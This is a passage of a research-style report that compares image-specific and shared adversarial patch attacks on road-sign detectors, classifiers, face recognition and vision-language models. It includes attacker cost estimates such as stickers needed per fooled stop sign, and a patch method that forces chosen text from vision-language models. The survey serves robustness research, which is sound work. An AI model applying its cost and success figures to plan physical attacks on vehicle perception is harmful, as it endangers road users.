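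All these figures are averages that weight the 11 classes equally, regardless of how many signs each contains. More than half of the signs are circles (7,971), and only 133 are pentagons. On defended YOLOF, the RP2 patches succeeded on 40.6% of pentagons and 3.6% of circles. Pentagons contribute 3.7 points of the 17.7% average, although they make up less than 1% of the signs. Weighting the classes by number of signs lowers the average to about 9%. The published comparison does not break down the results for tailored patches on defended detectors by class, so the weighted gap for those detectors is unknown.

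### The gap on an undefended detector

The published paper compares shared and tailored patches only on defended detectors. In the appendix, the researchers say they computed per-instance results only for Faster R-CNN, but the comparison lists three detectors. That statement is probably left over from the first version of the paper, from 2022, which has an almost identical sentence about an experiment on an undefended Faster R-CNN. The researchers later replaced that experiment.

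In the 2022 experiment, per-class patches succeeded on 24.7% of signs and per-instance patches on 35.2%, a gap of 10.5 points and a ratio of 1.4. This version also gives averages weighted by the number of signs, which are 17.7% and 26.4%, a gap of 8.7 points and a ratio of 1.5. Again, the per-instance search was shorter, with 200 steps per patch instead of 1,000, and the per-class patches had to work on new signs.

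The gap in points is about the same as on the defended Faster R-CNN of 2023, but the ratio is less than half as large. That would fit Gupta and colleagues' finding that tailored patterns have less in common when the model is adversarially trained. The support is weak, because Hingun and colleagues also changed the attack between the two versions, from ShapeShifter in 2022 to *DPatch* in 2023, and adjusted the lighting formula.

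Such changes can matter more than tailoring. Between the 2022 and 2023 versions, the average success of a per-class patch on undefended Faster R-CNN rose from 24.7% to 39.2%, and success on octagons rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. The lighting adjustment can't explain the increase, since the newer setting weakened attacks on Faster R-CNN in the researchers' tests.

### Why some signs are much easier to attack

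Success varies widely between classes even when the patch size is fixed. In the 2023 results for undefended Faster R-CNN, per-class patches succeeded on 89.1% of small diamonds but only 3.8% of upside-down triangles. This is possibly because some classes contain more varied signs than others. A single patch might work less well on circles, which include dozens of designs, than on octagons, which nearly all read "STOP" or its equivalent.

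The 2022 experiment can test this idea because it gives tailored results for each class. If mixing designs caused most of the differences between classes, tailoring should largely remove them. The table also shows how much of a sign a 10-by-10-inch patch covers, calculated from the standard sign sizes (taking a diamond's size as its side length).

| Class | Share of sign covered | Per-class ASR, 2022 | Per-instance ASR, 2022 | Per-class ASR, 2023 |
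|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Triangle | 18% | 24.6% | 35.3% | 65.7% |
| Small diamond | 18% | 68.3% | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| Square | 18% | 52.0% | 72.5% | 80.1% |
| Circle | 15% | 12.7% | 20.1% | 26.2% |
| Pentagon | about 10% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | under 2% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Octagon | 9% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 27.7% |
| Medium rectangle | 9% | 27.4% | 44.2% | 34.0% |
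| Large diamond | 8% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 16.7% | 22.0% | 10.2% |

Per-instance success still ranged from 1.7% to 88.1% across classes, in nearly the same order as per-class success. Differences in sign design within a class therefore explain little of the spread. Tailoring patches to individual signs also did not help mixed classes more in relative terms, since it multiplied success by 1.6 on circles and by 2.0 on octagons. The octagon figures rest on few successes, because the test included at most 637 octagons, so 2.5% is at most 16 signs and 5.0% at most 32.

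The share of the sign that the patch covers is a better guide to attack success. In 2023, the four classes with the most coverage had success rates of 62% or more, and no other class exceeded 34%. Coverage doesn't explain everything, because upside-down triangles were much harder to attack than octagons and medium rectangles with similar coverage. Their outline may be enough to identify them, and a patch in the middle of the sign doesn't touch it.

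The class definitions could also explain some of the difference in attack success between small and large diamonds. Both have the same shape, so the detector has to distinguish them by size. A patch that makes every diamond look large would succeed on all the small ones and fail on all the large ones. The benchmark would count each small diamond classified as large as an error, but this would hardly matter to a car that still reads the warning correctly.

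The average gap does not represent stop signs well. On the undefended 2022 detector, making a patch for each photograph instead of each class raised attack success by 26.1 percentage points on small rectangles but only 2.5 on octagons, and even the per-instance patches failed on 95% of the detected octagons. Per-class patches succeeded much more often on octagons in 2023, but no one has published comparable per-instance results.

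### Sturdy detectors or weak attacks

Hingun and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their per-instance results. Detectors may be more robust to physical attacks than researchers expected, which would make them easier to defend, or existing attack methods may be far from the best possible. The group first proposed both explanations in 2022, when tailored patches failed on about two thirds of signs even though the attacker knew exactly how each photograph would look. In the published version, they tentatively conclude that the adversarially trained detectors really are robust on this task, and they call for more research because the result is so surprising.

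Three of their other experiments are relevant to the choice. In one, they enlarged the patch to a pair of 10-by-20-inch rectangles. In another, they attacked synthetic signs with the small patch, and in the third they covered the whole sign. The table gives the per-class success rates.

| Detector | Small patch, real signs | Large patches, real signs | Small patch, synthetic signs | Whole sign covered, real signs |
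|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 39.2% | 82.0% | 73.1% | 99.7% |
| YOLOF | 38.9% | 86.1% | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| DINO | 28.0% | 83.5% | 56.9% | 99.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, defended | 5.1% | 53.6% | 43.9% | 99.2% |
| YOLOF, defended | 12.7% | 64.3% | 73.4% | 99.1% |
| DINO, defended | 0.1% | 4.3% | 22.6% | 66.2% |

The larger patches defeat every detector except defended DINO on more than half of the signs, so the attack method can clearly work when it has enough room. But two 10-by-20-inch patches cover 37% of an octagon and 72% of a square, which also hides much of the sign from the detector. Testing blank patches of the same size would show how much of the increase in attack success comes from hiding the sign. The large-patch results don't show how close the small patches come to the best possible ones of their size.

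The test on synthetic signs is more informative. The researchers pasted one drawing per sign class onto 2,000 street scenes, with random positions and rotations of up to 15 degrees but no lighting adjustment. Small patches then succeeded on 43.9% of signs against defended Faster R-CNN, compared with 5.1% on real signs. The defended detector therefore resists a patch dimmed by realistic light much better than one shown at full contrast on a standard drawing.

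Lighting explains a good part of the difference between synthetic and real signs on the undefended detectors too. When the researchers removed the lighting adjustment from real signs, success rose by 14 points on Faster R-CNN, where the full difference is 34 points, and by 23 on YOLOF, where it is 50. The rest could come from the variety of real signs, camera angles and distances, which make one shared patch harder to find. High success on synthetic signs also shows that the search can find strong patches when every sign in a class looks the same.

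The clearest evidence of weak attacks comes from patches that cover the whole sign, tested against defended DINO. These patches succeeded on 63.9% of squares and 46.7% of circles when made with DPatch, but on only 7.4% of squares and 9.4% of circles when made with RP2. The signs and the allowed patches were the same, so RP2 failed to find patches that would have worked much better. Since RP2 fell 56 points short of DPatch on covered squares, it may also fall short with small patches.

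The same experiment shows that REAP-S makes the task easy for a detector that relies on outlines. With the entire face of each sign covered, defended DINO still recognised 98% of the small diamonds it had detected before, but only about 5% of the large ones, apparently because it labelled most covered diamonds "small". On the 100-class version, where the outline isn't enough to tell signs apart, the covering patch succeeded on 78% of signs.

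But reliance on outlines can't fully explain DINO's resistance to smaller patches. On the 100-class version, defended DINO missed 9.4% of unpatched signs, 1.8% of signs with a small patch and 3.6% of signs with two large patches, so it must have used information from the uncovered part of each sign. The attacker had only five images per class in this version, so these shared patches may also have been less effective on new signs.

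Hingun and colleagues tried to strengthen the small patch by adding random colour changes and noise during optimisation, but the share of missed signs stayed almost the same. Across *DPatch* and RP2, each with two optimisers, average success on undefended Faster R-CNN ranged only from 37.9% to 41.2%. On undefended YOLOF it ranged from 38.9% to 48.0%, a difference nearly as large as the measured benefit of tailoring.

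Both readings are partly right. Realistic lighting weakens small patches, and adversarial training weakens them further on Faster R-CNN and YOLOF. The near-zero rates on DINO are less reliable, because patches from elsewhere did better than those made for DINO, and one standard attack performed badly even with the sign covered. Stronger attacks could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether they improve shared or tailored patches more.

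The headline figures depend on the version of the benchmark. On the 100-class version, a small patch raised undefended detectors' miss rate by 11 to 18 percentage points. For REAP-S, the published text gives a rise of 8 to 12 points, but the accompanying table shows 23 to 32. The text also concludes that visible patches fool undefended models on less than 28% of signs, although the small patch's rates on REAP-S are 28.0% to 39.2%.

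### Road-sign studies since 2023

No one appears to have repeated the REAP comparison since 2023. Later road-sign studies have tested one kind of patch at a time, often on classifiers instead of detectors. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024), for example, presents a search for a single patch layout that works on all stop signs. On 100 stop-sign images, plain-coloured patches reached an average success rate of 94.5% and patches made from pictures reached 75.33%.

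Those rates are far above the 27.7% for octagons in REAP-S, but the targets were LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, two small classifiers built for road signs. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) found these standard targets significantly easier to fool than general-purpose networks. They also tested models trained on American signs by moving a camera towards printed, altered stop signs. The attack produced the intended wrong label 100% of the time on LISA-CNN and never on another road-sign network. A high success rate on LISA-CNN may therefore be due more to the classifier than to the patch.

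Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, attacked LISA-CNN with plain black or white rectangles. They varied the rectangles' size and position on images of a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign, looking for one position that fooled the classifier on all three. They nearly always found one, and the classifier most often labelled the signs as pedestrian crossings. They tested the stickers on the same three images they used for the search, so the results don't show how well a sticker works on new signs.

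Etim and Szefer report only the shared positions, but their search could also have measured the benefit of tailoring with almost no extra computation. It already scores every position on every sign, so choosing the best position for each sign separately would give the tailored result.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* reports an August 2026 test of a patch made for one type of sign. The patch was two printed bars that covered about 19% of a real "Speed Limit 35" sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances between 76 and 458 centimetres and ran four classifiers on the photos. Ordinary versions of the classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's defence misread it in 4. The experiment used a single sign and did not compare the patch with one shared across signs.

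## Other comparisons, including one that finds no gap

Outside road signs, researchers have measured very different effects from sharing a patch. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, found that tailored and shared patches lowered a detector's accuracy by the same average of 20.6 points. But the two matched only at the largest of three patch sizes, and the search for each tailored patch was much shorter than the search for a shared one. In a 2025 experiment on face recognition, moving a patch to other faces changed its success rate by between −25 and +4 points.

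### A patch that never touches its object

The patches in REAP sit on the signs they attack. Saha and colleagues instead put a patch in the top-left corner of a photograph, away from every object of the category they wanted to hide. YOLOv2, a widely used detector at the time, still failed to detect many of those objects. It processes the whole image in one pass, so its label for an object depends partly on the surroundings, and an attacker can exploit this with a patch that doesn't touch the object.

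For each possible box, YOLOv2 estimates the probability that it contains an object and, if it does, the probability of each category. The attack lowers only the chosen category's probability, where objects of that category really are. An attacker could also lower mAP by filling the image with false detections, but Saha and colleagues considered a missed pedestrian more harmful than an imaginary one, so they excluded false detections at the patch when calculating mAP.

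The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a standard dataset with 20 labelled categories. Each image measured 416 by 416 pixels and the patch 100 by 100, just under 6% of the area. For the tailored attack, the researchers made a new patch for every image. For the shared attack, they split each category's images in half, optimised one patch on the first half and tested it on the second. They call this patch universal, but in the terms used here it is per-class.

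| Patch | mAP without patch | mAP with patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | 76.04 | 55.42 | 20.62 |
| One per category, on unseen images | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.61 |

A plain white patch or random noise in the same corner did not lower mAP, so the damage comes from the pattern. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes, the shared attack also lowered average precision (AP, the figure for one category) from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The researchers did not try tailored patches on KITTI.

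### Why the tie doesn't show equal strength

By the inequality, the best per-class and per-instance patches would perform equally well only if tailoring a patch to an individual image never improved the attack. More likely, the per-instance search stopped before finding the best patches.

The tailored search took at most 250 steps per image. The shared search went through its training images 100 times, taking 10 steps per image each time, and every step updated the same patch. That is about 1,000 steps per training image, or 68,000 steps for aeroplanes, which had 68 training images. The shared search took at least twice as many steps as the tailored searches for all images combined. The tailored search also used a learning rate ten times as high, so it adjusted the pixels more coarsely.

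The tailored search ended early if YOLOv2 no longer detected the category. Stopping early does not weaken the attack if the stopping rule counts the same detections as the evaluation, which included any with a confidence of 0.5% or more. If the rule ignored the lowest-confidence detections, they could still raise the measured mAP. The 250-step limit probably matters more, because it ended the search on images where YOLOv2 still found the object.

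More steps may not help, however. Saha and colleagues also ran a tailored attack that used up to 2,000 steps per image to try to lower the probability that any object was present, and it reduced mAP only to 58.49. That attack had a different objective from the original one, so its result doesn't show what 2,000 steps would have achieved in the original.

The two attacks also ran on different images. The tailored attack used all the suitable photographs of a category, and the shared attack was tested on half of them. In small categories this changes the AP before any patch is applied, so the drop in AP is a fairer measure than the final AP. For sheep, YOLOv2's AP without a patch was 79.90 on the full set and 89.05 on the half. With patches, it was 55.53 for the tailored attack and 69.87 for the shared one. Nearly two thirds of that 14-point gap comes from the easier images in the half set.

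| Category | Training images for shared patch | Drop, tailored | Drop, shared | Advantage of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 68 | 34.2 | 49.6 | −15.4 |
| Cat | 80 | 23.7 | 36.2 | −12.5 |
| Train | 74 | 35.3 | 45.5 | −10.2 |
| Car | 255 | 17.6 | 19.2 | −1.6 |
| Sheep | 36 | 24.4 | 19.2 | +5.2 |
| Person | 643 | 15.8 | 10.2 | +5.5 |
| Cow | 43 | 31.2 | 23.8 | +7.3 |
| Sofa | 136 | 15.7 | 4.9 | +10.8 |

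Tailored patches did more damage in 11 of the 20 categories and shared patches in the other 9, so the averages are equal only because large differences happen to cancel out.

The aeroplane result is strong evidence that the tailored search missed better patches. The attacker optimised the shared patch on half of the same photographs and tested it on the other half. Pasting it on all of them would very likely have done more damage than the 136 tailored patches. The true benefit of tailoring on YOLOv2 is then larger than zero, though these experiments don't show how large it is.

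A shortage of training images may explain why the shared patch did worse in some categories. Sheep, cows and buses had the fewest images, between 36 and 51, and tailored patches did better in all three. But tailored patches also did better for people, a category with 643 images.

### The gap at smaller sizes

Saha and colleagues repeated both attacks with smaller patches. The results, reported in an appendix, show that sharing one patch across images can reduce attack success.

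| Patch size in pixels | Share of image | mAP drop, tailored | mAP drop, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 1.4% | 2.27 | 0.38 |
| 75 × 75 | 3.3% | 9.25 | 4.60 |
| 100 × 100 | 5.8% | 20.62 | 20.61 |

At 75 by 75 pixels, tailored patches lowered AP twice as much on average as the shared patch, and they were more effective in 18 of the 20 categories. For trains, they lowered AP by 13.6 points, compared with 2.6 for the shared patch. At the larger size, the shared patch was more effective than the tailored ones.

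A larger patch may have enough room for features that work on many images, so sharing one patch across images would reduce attack success less. It also has more pixels to set, and the tailored search's 250 steps may be too few to set them well. Running that search for longer at each patch size would distinguish between these explanations, but Saha and colleagues didn't do this.

A small gap also appeared on a version of YOLOv2 defended by training it to rely less on an object's surroundings. The large tailored patches lowered its mAP by 14.5 points and the shared ones by 11.3.

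Tailoring gained between 3 and 11 points in REAP, where a shared patch had to work across different camera angles and lighting. The corner patch appears at the same pixels and at full contrast in every image, so a shared version has less variation to handle. Sharing could therefore reduce attack success less for corner patches than for stickers on signs, however long the search runs.

### Patches that nearly always succeed

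An earlier study from the same university has a similar ceiling effect. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) tried to hide patches from Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. They also made ordinary patches for comparison. Each patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, or 8.2% of the area, and usually sat in the top-left corner.

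Ordinary patches tailored to each image, using 750 steps per image, made the classifier VGG19 give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.98% of 50,000 photographs. The researchers tested universal patches only on GAIN, a related classifier whose training included guidance on which parts of an image to use. They made one patch for each of 20 target labels and tested each patch on new images.

| Patches on GAIN | Tailored | Universal, lowest and highest label | Universal, average |
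|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.34% | 92.6–100% | 98.8% |
| Also hidden from the heatmap | 94.70% | 34.3–99.9% | 93.6% |

The universal patches look stronger in the first row, but they had an easier task. Each tailored patch had to produce the label that the classifier ranked least likely for that image. A universal patch had to produce the same target label on every image, including those the classifier already rated as somewhat similar to the target. Some test photographs may have contained the target object.

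In the second row, success for the target label "cow" fell from 100% to 34.3% when the universal patch also had to stay out of the heatmap, while success with tailored patches didn't fall. But Subramanya and colleagues gave the heatmap 9,000 times as much weight in the universal search, so more success was traded for concealment. The row therefore doesn't show that a shared patch is harder to hide, either.

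Success rates this close to 100% leave little room for a gap. A stricter test can reveal one, as it did when Karmon and colleagues also required 90% confidence.

The experiments on YOLOv2, VGG19 and GAIN are early work on patch attacks, and newer networks have since replaced all three. The experiments still show how patch size, search length and choice of label can hide a gap.

### Whole-image noise on newer models

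A more recent paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025), compares many attacks, though it uses noise over the whole image instead of patches. It tests seven models trained on unlabelled photographs (self-supervised models) and one trained on labelled photographs, running 18 versions of tailored attacks and 16 universal ones on each. The table shows the accuracy some of these models kept on ImageNet under attack, with the strongest attacks taken from the paper's supplementary material.

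| Model | No attack | Tailored, average | Universal, average | Strongest tailored | Strongest universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.13% | 31.39% | 37.99% | 0.00% | 1.89% |
| SimCLR | 68.90% | 26.63% | 38.25% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 33.14% | 40.24% | 0.00% | 4.34% |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57% | 34.04% | 47.82% | 0.00% | 3.08% |
| MoCoV3, transformer version | 73.21% | 30.42% | 26.31% | 0.00% | 0.10% |

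On all eight main models, the average tailored attack did 7 to 15 points more damage than the average shared attack. These averages are weak evidence about the effect of sharing because they mix strong attacks with very weak ones. One of the tailored attacks changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised model at 73.27%. If the attacker can choose the strongest attack of each kind, the gap on these models shrinks to between 1 and 4 points.

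On the transformer version of MoCoV3, universal attacks did more damage on average than tailored ones. The inequality implies that this reversal comes from the choice of attacks and their settings.

The noise limit alone can matter far more than whether images share a perturbation. When Çağatan and colleagues quadrupled the limit for one tailored attack, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 35.39% to 0.28%. Their supplementary material lists limits only for two families of tailored attack, so it isn't clear whether the universal attacks had the same limits.

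Although these percentages don't apply to patches, averaging causes the same problem there. If a study averages several patch attacks of each kind, the result may depend mostly on how many weak attacks it includes.

Çağatan and colleagues also retrained the eight models on new collections of images and compared their vulnerability before and after. The models most vulnerable to universal noise before retraining were mostly still the most vulnerable afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order). For tailored noise, the correlation was only 0.12. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the difference suggests that weaknesses to universal noise survive retraining better than weaknesses to tailored noise. It would be worth testing whether the same is true of patches.

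### One person's patch on other faces

Face recognition gives a more direct test of how well a patch made for one image works on others. A face recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers and accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are similar enough. In *SAP-DIFF*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) used only a model's outputs to make patches in the form of face masks, each made to cause the model to mistake one particular person for another. They then put a random selection of them on 500 other faces and checked whether the model still recognised the intended person.

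| Model | Success on the original pairs | Success on other faces | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.0% | 73.0% | −25.0 |
| CosFace | 93.2% | 85.6% | −7.6 |
| FaceNet | 95.0% | 99.2% | +4.2 |

By contrast, the single-image squares of Karmon and colleagues failed when moved to another photograph. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the features in their masks. They start from a blend of the two faces and use an image generator to push the mask away from the wearer's features and towards the other person's. These features may not depend much on who wears the mask. The mask also hides the same part of every wearer's face, which probably helps.

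No one optimised these masks for many wearers. A mask designed for sharing might do better than 73% on ArcFace, so the 25-point loss doesn't measure how much the best shared mask would lose. The gain on FaceNet doesn't show that sharing helps either, because either the original pairs were harder or the search for their masks missed better ones.

Masks transferred much less well to other models than to other faces. Masks made on FaceNet succeeded in at most 6% of attempts on three commercial face recognition services. Optimising them against FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together raised success to 75.5% on one service, but only to 5.5% and 19.5% on the others.

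### Choosing a place for each image

An attacker who tailors a patch to one image can also choose where to put it. Saha et al. and Subramanya et al. fixed the position for both kinds of patch, so their tailored patches didn't have this advantage.

In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the patch position vary. They attacked four vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Their method divides an image into 49 tiles and blanks each in turn to measure how much the answer changes. It then alters up to four of the most sensitive tiles, about 8% of the image, until the answer is close to a text the attacker chose. In most of the experiments, it also limits how far pixel values can change, which ordinary patch attacks do not do.

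For the shared version, Ai and colleagues averaged the sensitivity of each tile over the whole test set and optimised one pattern for all images. Under the same limits, the shared pattern took more queries and ended further from the chosen text. They optimised it on the same images they used for testing, so unfamiliar images can't explain the difference. Ai and colleagues attribute it to the sensitive regions being in different places in different images.

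Location can matter a lot, as another of their experiments shows. When they picked tiles at random in an image-labelling task, the similarity between the answer and the chosen text fell from 0.84–0.88 to 0.69–0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Random tiles are probably worse than the best common ones, so this drop overstates the loss from using a shared pattern. A patch on stop signs should lose less, because the attacker can put it at the same spot on every sign.

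### Which results can be compared

Most recent studies of patches still test only one kind. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) builds a large collection of patched images using only universal patches. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* reports that its tailored patches hid 77.5% of objects, and lists this beside the result for the universal patch of Liu and colleagues, which lowered another detector's mAP from 65.70% to zero. The two results were obtained with different measures and different access to the model, so comparing them doesn't show how much tailoring helps.

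The table below brings together the studies that ran both kinds of attack. For Saha and colleagues, success means the drop in mAP.

| Study and model | Size | Made for | Steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 1.4% of image | one image | up to 250 | 2.27 points |
| same | 1.4% | one category | about 1,000 per training image | 0.38 points |
| same | 3.3% | one image | up to 250 | 9.25 points |
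| same | 3.3% | one category | about 1,000 per training image | 4.60 points |
| same | 5.8% | one image | up to 250 | 20.62 points |
| same | 5.8% | one category | about 1,000 per training image | 20.61 points |
| Subramanya and colleagues, VGG19 | 8.2% | one image | 750 | 99.98% |
| same, GAIN | 8.2% | one image | 750 | 94.34% |
| same, GAIN | 8.2% | any image | not reported | 92.6–100% |
| Çağatan and colleagues, supervised model | whole image | one image | varies by attack | 31.39% accuracy left |
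| same | whole image | any image | varies by attack | 37.99% accuracy left |
| Wang, Yao and colleagues, ArcFace | face mask | one pair of faces | 25 queries on average | 98.0% |
| same | face mask | one pair, moved to other faces | no further search | 73.0% |
| Ai and colleagues, four models | up to 8.2% | one image | 100 per tile | similarity 0.80–0.88 |
| same | same limits | all test images | more queries | lower similarity |

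Rows from different studies can't be compared because the models, tasks and measures all differ. Rows from Saha and colleagues with the same patch size can be compared, allowing for the unequal searches and image sets. The two ArcFace rows show how well a finished mask works on new faces, but not how well a shared mask could work. The GAIN rows differ in how the researchers chose the wrong label, and those from Çağatan and colleagues average over different kinds of attack, so neither pair measures the effect of sharing. The last pair, from Ai and colleagues, is closest to the comparison in the inequality because both sides use the same images, models and limits.

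## What each kind of patch costs and what partial tailoring buys

In several of the comparisons so far, researchers cut the tailored searches short because they had thousands of patches to make, whereas an attacker with a single victim needs only one. In REAP, a tailored patch took roughly 43 seconds to make on one GPU, while a patch for a whole class took at least ten times as much computing. Tailoring therefore takes more computing overall only when there are many victims. An attacker can also tailor just part of the attack, such as the position of a fixed pattern. In the closest available comparisons, this raised the success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points.

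### Five kinds of cost

An attacker pays in computing time, queries to the model, example images, knowledge of the victim, and the work of printing and placing stickers.

| Cost | One patch per victim | One patch per class |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | a search for each victim, with one image per step | a search for each class, with one or more images per step |
| Queries | one for each trial patch | one for each trial patch on each example image |
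| Example images | a picture of each victim | a set of pictures of the class |
| Knowledge | which object, and how the camera will see it | what kind of object |
| Printing and placing | a different print for each victim | copies of one print |

Knowledge of the victim is the hardest of these to get. Hingun and colleagues call their own per-instance attack "particularly unrealistic" because nobody can predict how a passing camera will photograph a sign. They find the per-class patch more alarming, since an attacker could hand out a few sticker designs that work on millions of signs. People putting them up wouldn't need a computer, a photograph of the sign or any knowledge of the model.

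### When a tailored patch is cheaper

Let t be the cost of making one tailored patch and s the cost of making one shared patch for a class. For N victims that belong to K classes,

total cost of tailored patches = N·t

total cost of shared patches = K·s

Tailoring and sharing take the same total time when N = K·s/t. Suppose a class patch takes five hours to make and a tailored patch takes 15 minutes, so that s/t is 20. If all the victims are stop signs, K is 1, and tailoring takes less time for fewer than 20 signs. If the attacker targets ten signs from ten different classes, tailoring takes 2.5 hours, compared with 50 hours for sharing.

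With a single victim, N and K are both 1, so the attacker only has to compare t with s. The tailored patch usually takes less compute because its search doesn't have to suit other signs. The exception is when the attacker can download a finished shared patch. Downloading one of Pintor and colleagues' ten universal patches, for example, saves 300,000 passes of an image through a classifier, because each patch was updated 5,000 times using 20 images and three classifiers per update.

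Printing and placing a sticker costs about the same for both kinds of patch, so it doesn't move the break-even point, but it does matter if the attacker counts the cost per success. On the defended Faster R-CNN in REAP, shared patches succeeded on 5.1% of signs and tailored ones on 16.0%, so an attacker has to put up about 20 shared stickers or 6 tailored ones for each sign the detector gets wrong.

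Let p be the time needed to place one sticker, and t the time needed to photograph a sign and make a patch for it. With very many victims, the time spent designing a shared patch becomes negligible, and each success takes p/0.051. Each success with tailored patches takes (t + p)/0.16, which is less as long as t is below about 2.1 times p. If placing a sticker takes ten minutes, the attacker can spend up to about 21 minutes on photographing each sign and making its patch. The REAP rates count single photographs, so this only illustrates the calculation, but it shows that tailoring can take less time per success even for a large number of signs.

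### A week of computing in REAP

The per-instance attack in REAP took about seven days on one Nvidia V100 graphics card. If it covered every sign outside the attack images, it produced about 14,100 patches at 43 seconds each. At 100 steps per patch, that is 1.41 million steps, about 128 times as many as the 11,000 steps used for the 11 class patches, which took 1,000 steps each.

These counts may exaggerate the difference in computation. Each step in optimizing a tailored patch needs only one photograph, but a step in a class search can average over between one and all 50 attack images. Hingun and colleagues don't report how many images they used per step, so the table shows the computation for three possible values.

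| Images per step in the class search | Image passes for 11 class patches | Time for one class patch | Time for all 11 | Tailored patches for the price of one class patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 7 minutes | 1.3 hours | 10 |
| 10 | 110,000 | 1.2 hours | 13 hours | 100 |
| 50 | 550,000 | 6 hours | 2.7 days | 500 |

The times in the table are based on the assumptions that an image takes equally long to process in both searches and that the week covered one detector. Hingun and colleagues give per-instance results for three detectors. If the week covered all three, each tailored patch took about 14 seconds and all the times in the table would be a third as long, but the last column would stay the same.

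Tailoring patches to all 14,100 signs took 2.6 to 128 times as much computing as making the class patches. For one stop sign, though, the class patch took 10 to 500 times as much computing as the tailored patch.

The tailored search is faster partly because it runs for fewer steps. If it also ran for 1,000 steps, it would take about 7 minutes, the same as a class search with one image per step. A class search with 50 images per step would still take 50 times longer. But a sticker fitted to one real sign has to work from many viewpoints, so each step of its search may need many images too.

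Even six hours on one graphics card is a modest amount of computing time. It is unlikely to affect which kind of patch someone with one victim chooses.

### Queries to a black-box model

Some black-box models return a confidence score with each label, which shows whether a small change to the patch helped. Others return only the label, so most small changes seem to have no effect.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) uses random search, which needs the model's scores but not its gradients. Each step queries the model with a randomly altered image and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The changes start large and become smaller. The paper applies this method to 20-by-20-pixel patches made for single images, each covering 0.8% of the image, and to universal patches that aim at a chosen label. It reports very high success for the single-image patches and a clear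 improvement on earlier methods for the universal ones.

They fooled the classifier VGG on every image they tried by changing 150 scattered pixels, 0.3% of the image. This took an average of 171 queries per image, with a median of 25. The attacker can put scattered pixels wherever the model is most sensitive, so a compact patch of the same area would probably need more queries.

A shared patch takes more queries because the attacker has to try it on many images. In *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, Tao, An and colleagues (2023) made such patches using only the model's predicted labels. They optimised each patch on images of one class, so it is a per-class patch in this report's terms, although they call it universal. Each patch also targets one wrong label.

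The HardBeat attack tries random patterns in random positions and keeps the best one. It then adds random noise to the pattern, checks which noise produces the wanted label, and shifts the pattern in that direction. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes returns to an earlier patch that worked well or blends two of them.

For most datasets, Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries and 100 example images per patch, or 500 queries per image. CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong label. Against the classifier ResNet18, 7 of HardBeat's 90 patches succeeded on more than 90% of new images, 25 on more than 50%, and 30 on no more than 10%. A labels-only version of Sparse-RS exceeded 50% on only 9 pairs. On the pairs where HardBeat almost always failed, even white-box attacks had limited success, so more queries might not help much.

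More queries helped most on pairs of intermediate difficulty. Among the pairs that ended above 80% success, about half had passed 70% after 10,000 queries. The patch that makes frogs look like dogs took longer, reaching 60% after 25,000 queries and 95% after 50,000. More example images also helped. With 10 images, 12 patches succeeded more than half the time. With 50 images, 22 did, and with 100, 25 did.

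An attacker who wants to choose which wrong label the model gives needs a shared patch for each pair of true class and wrong label, so K in the cost formula counts these pairs. A German road-sign dataset used by Tao and colleagues has 43 classes, which make 1,806 pairs. At 25,000 queries per pair, a full set of patches would take about 45 million queries. Making every other sign read as one particular sign takes only 42 patches, or about a million queries.

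Tao and colleagues also attacked two models that they had trained on commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, to read house-number digits. With only 10 images and 240 queries per patch, their patches had an average success rate of 74% across ten pairs of digits on each service. On two models they trained themselves for the same digits, only 33 of the 90 patches for one model and 34 of the 90 for the other passed a 50% success rate, even with 50,000 queries. The difference is probably because the ten pairs were easy ones or the services' models were weaker.

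### Fitting the patch and its size to one image

PatchBandit, the attack in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, fits the patch's position, pattern and size to each image. It uses confidence scores to choose positions and adjust the pattern. It starts with a small patch and enlarges it when the search stalls. The attack succeeds if the confidence of the image's top label falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less.

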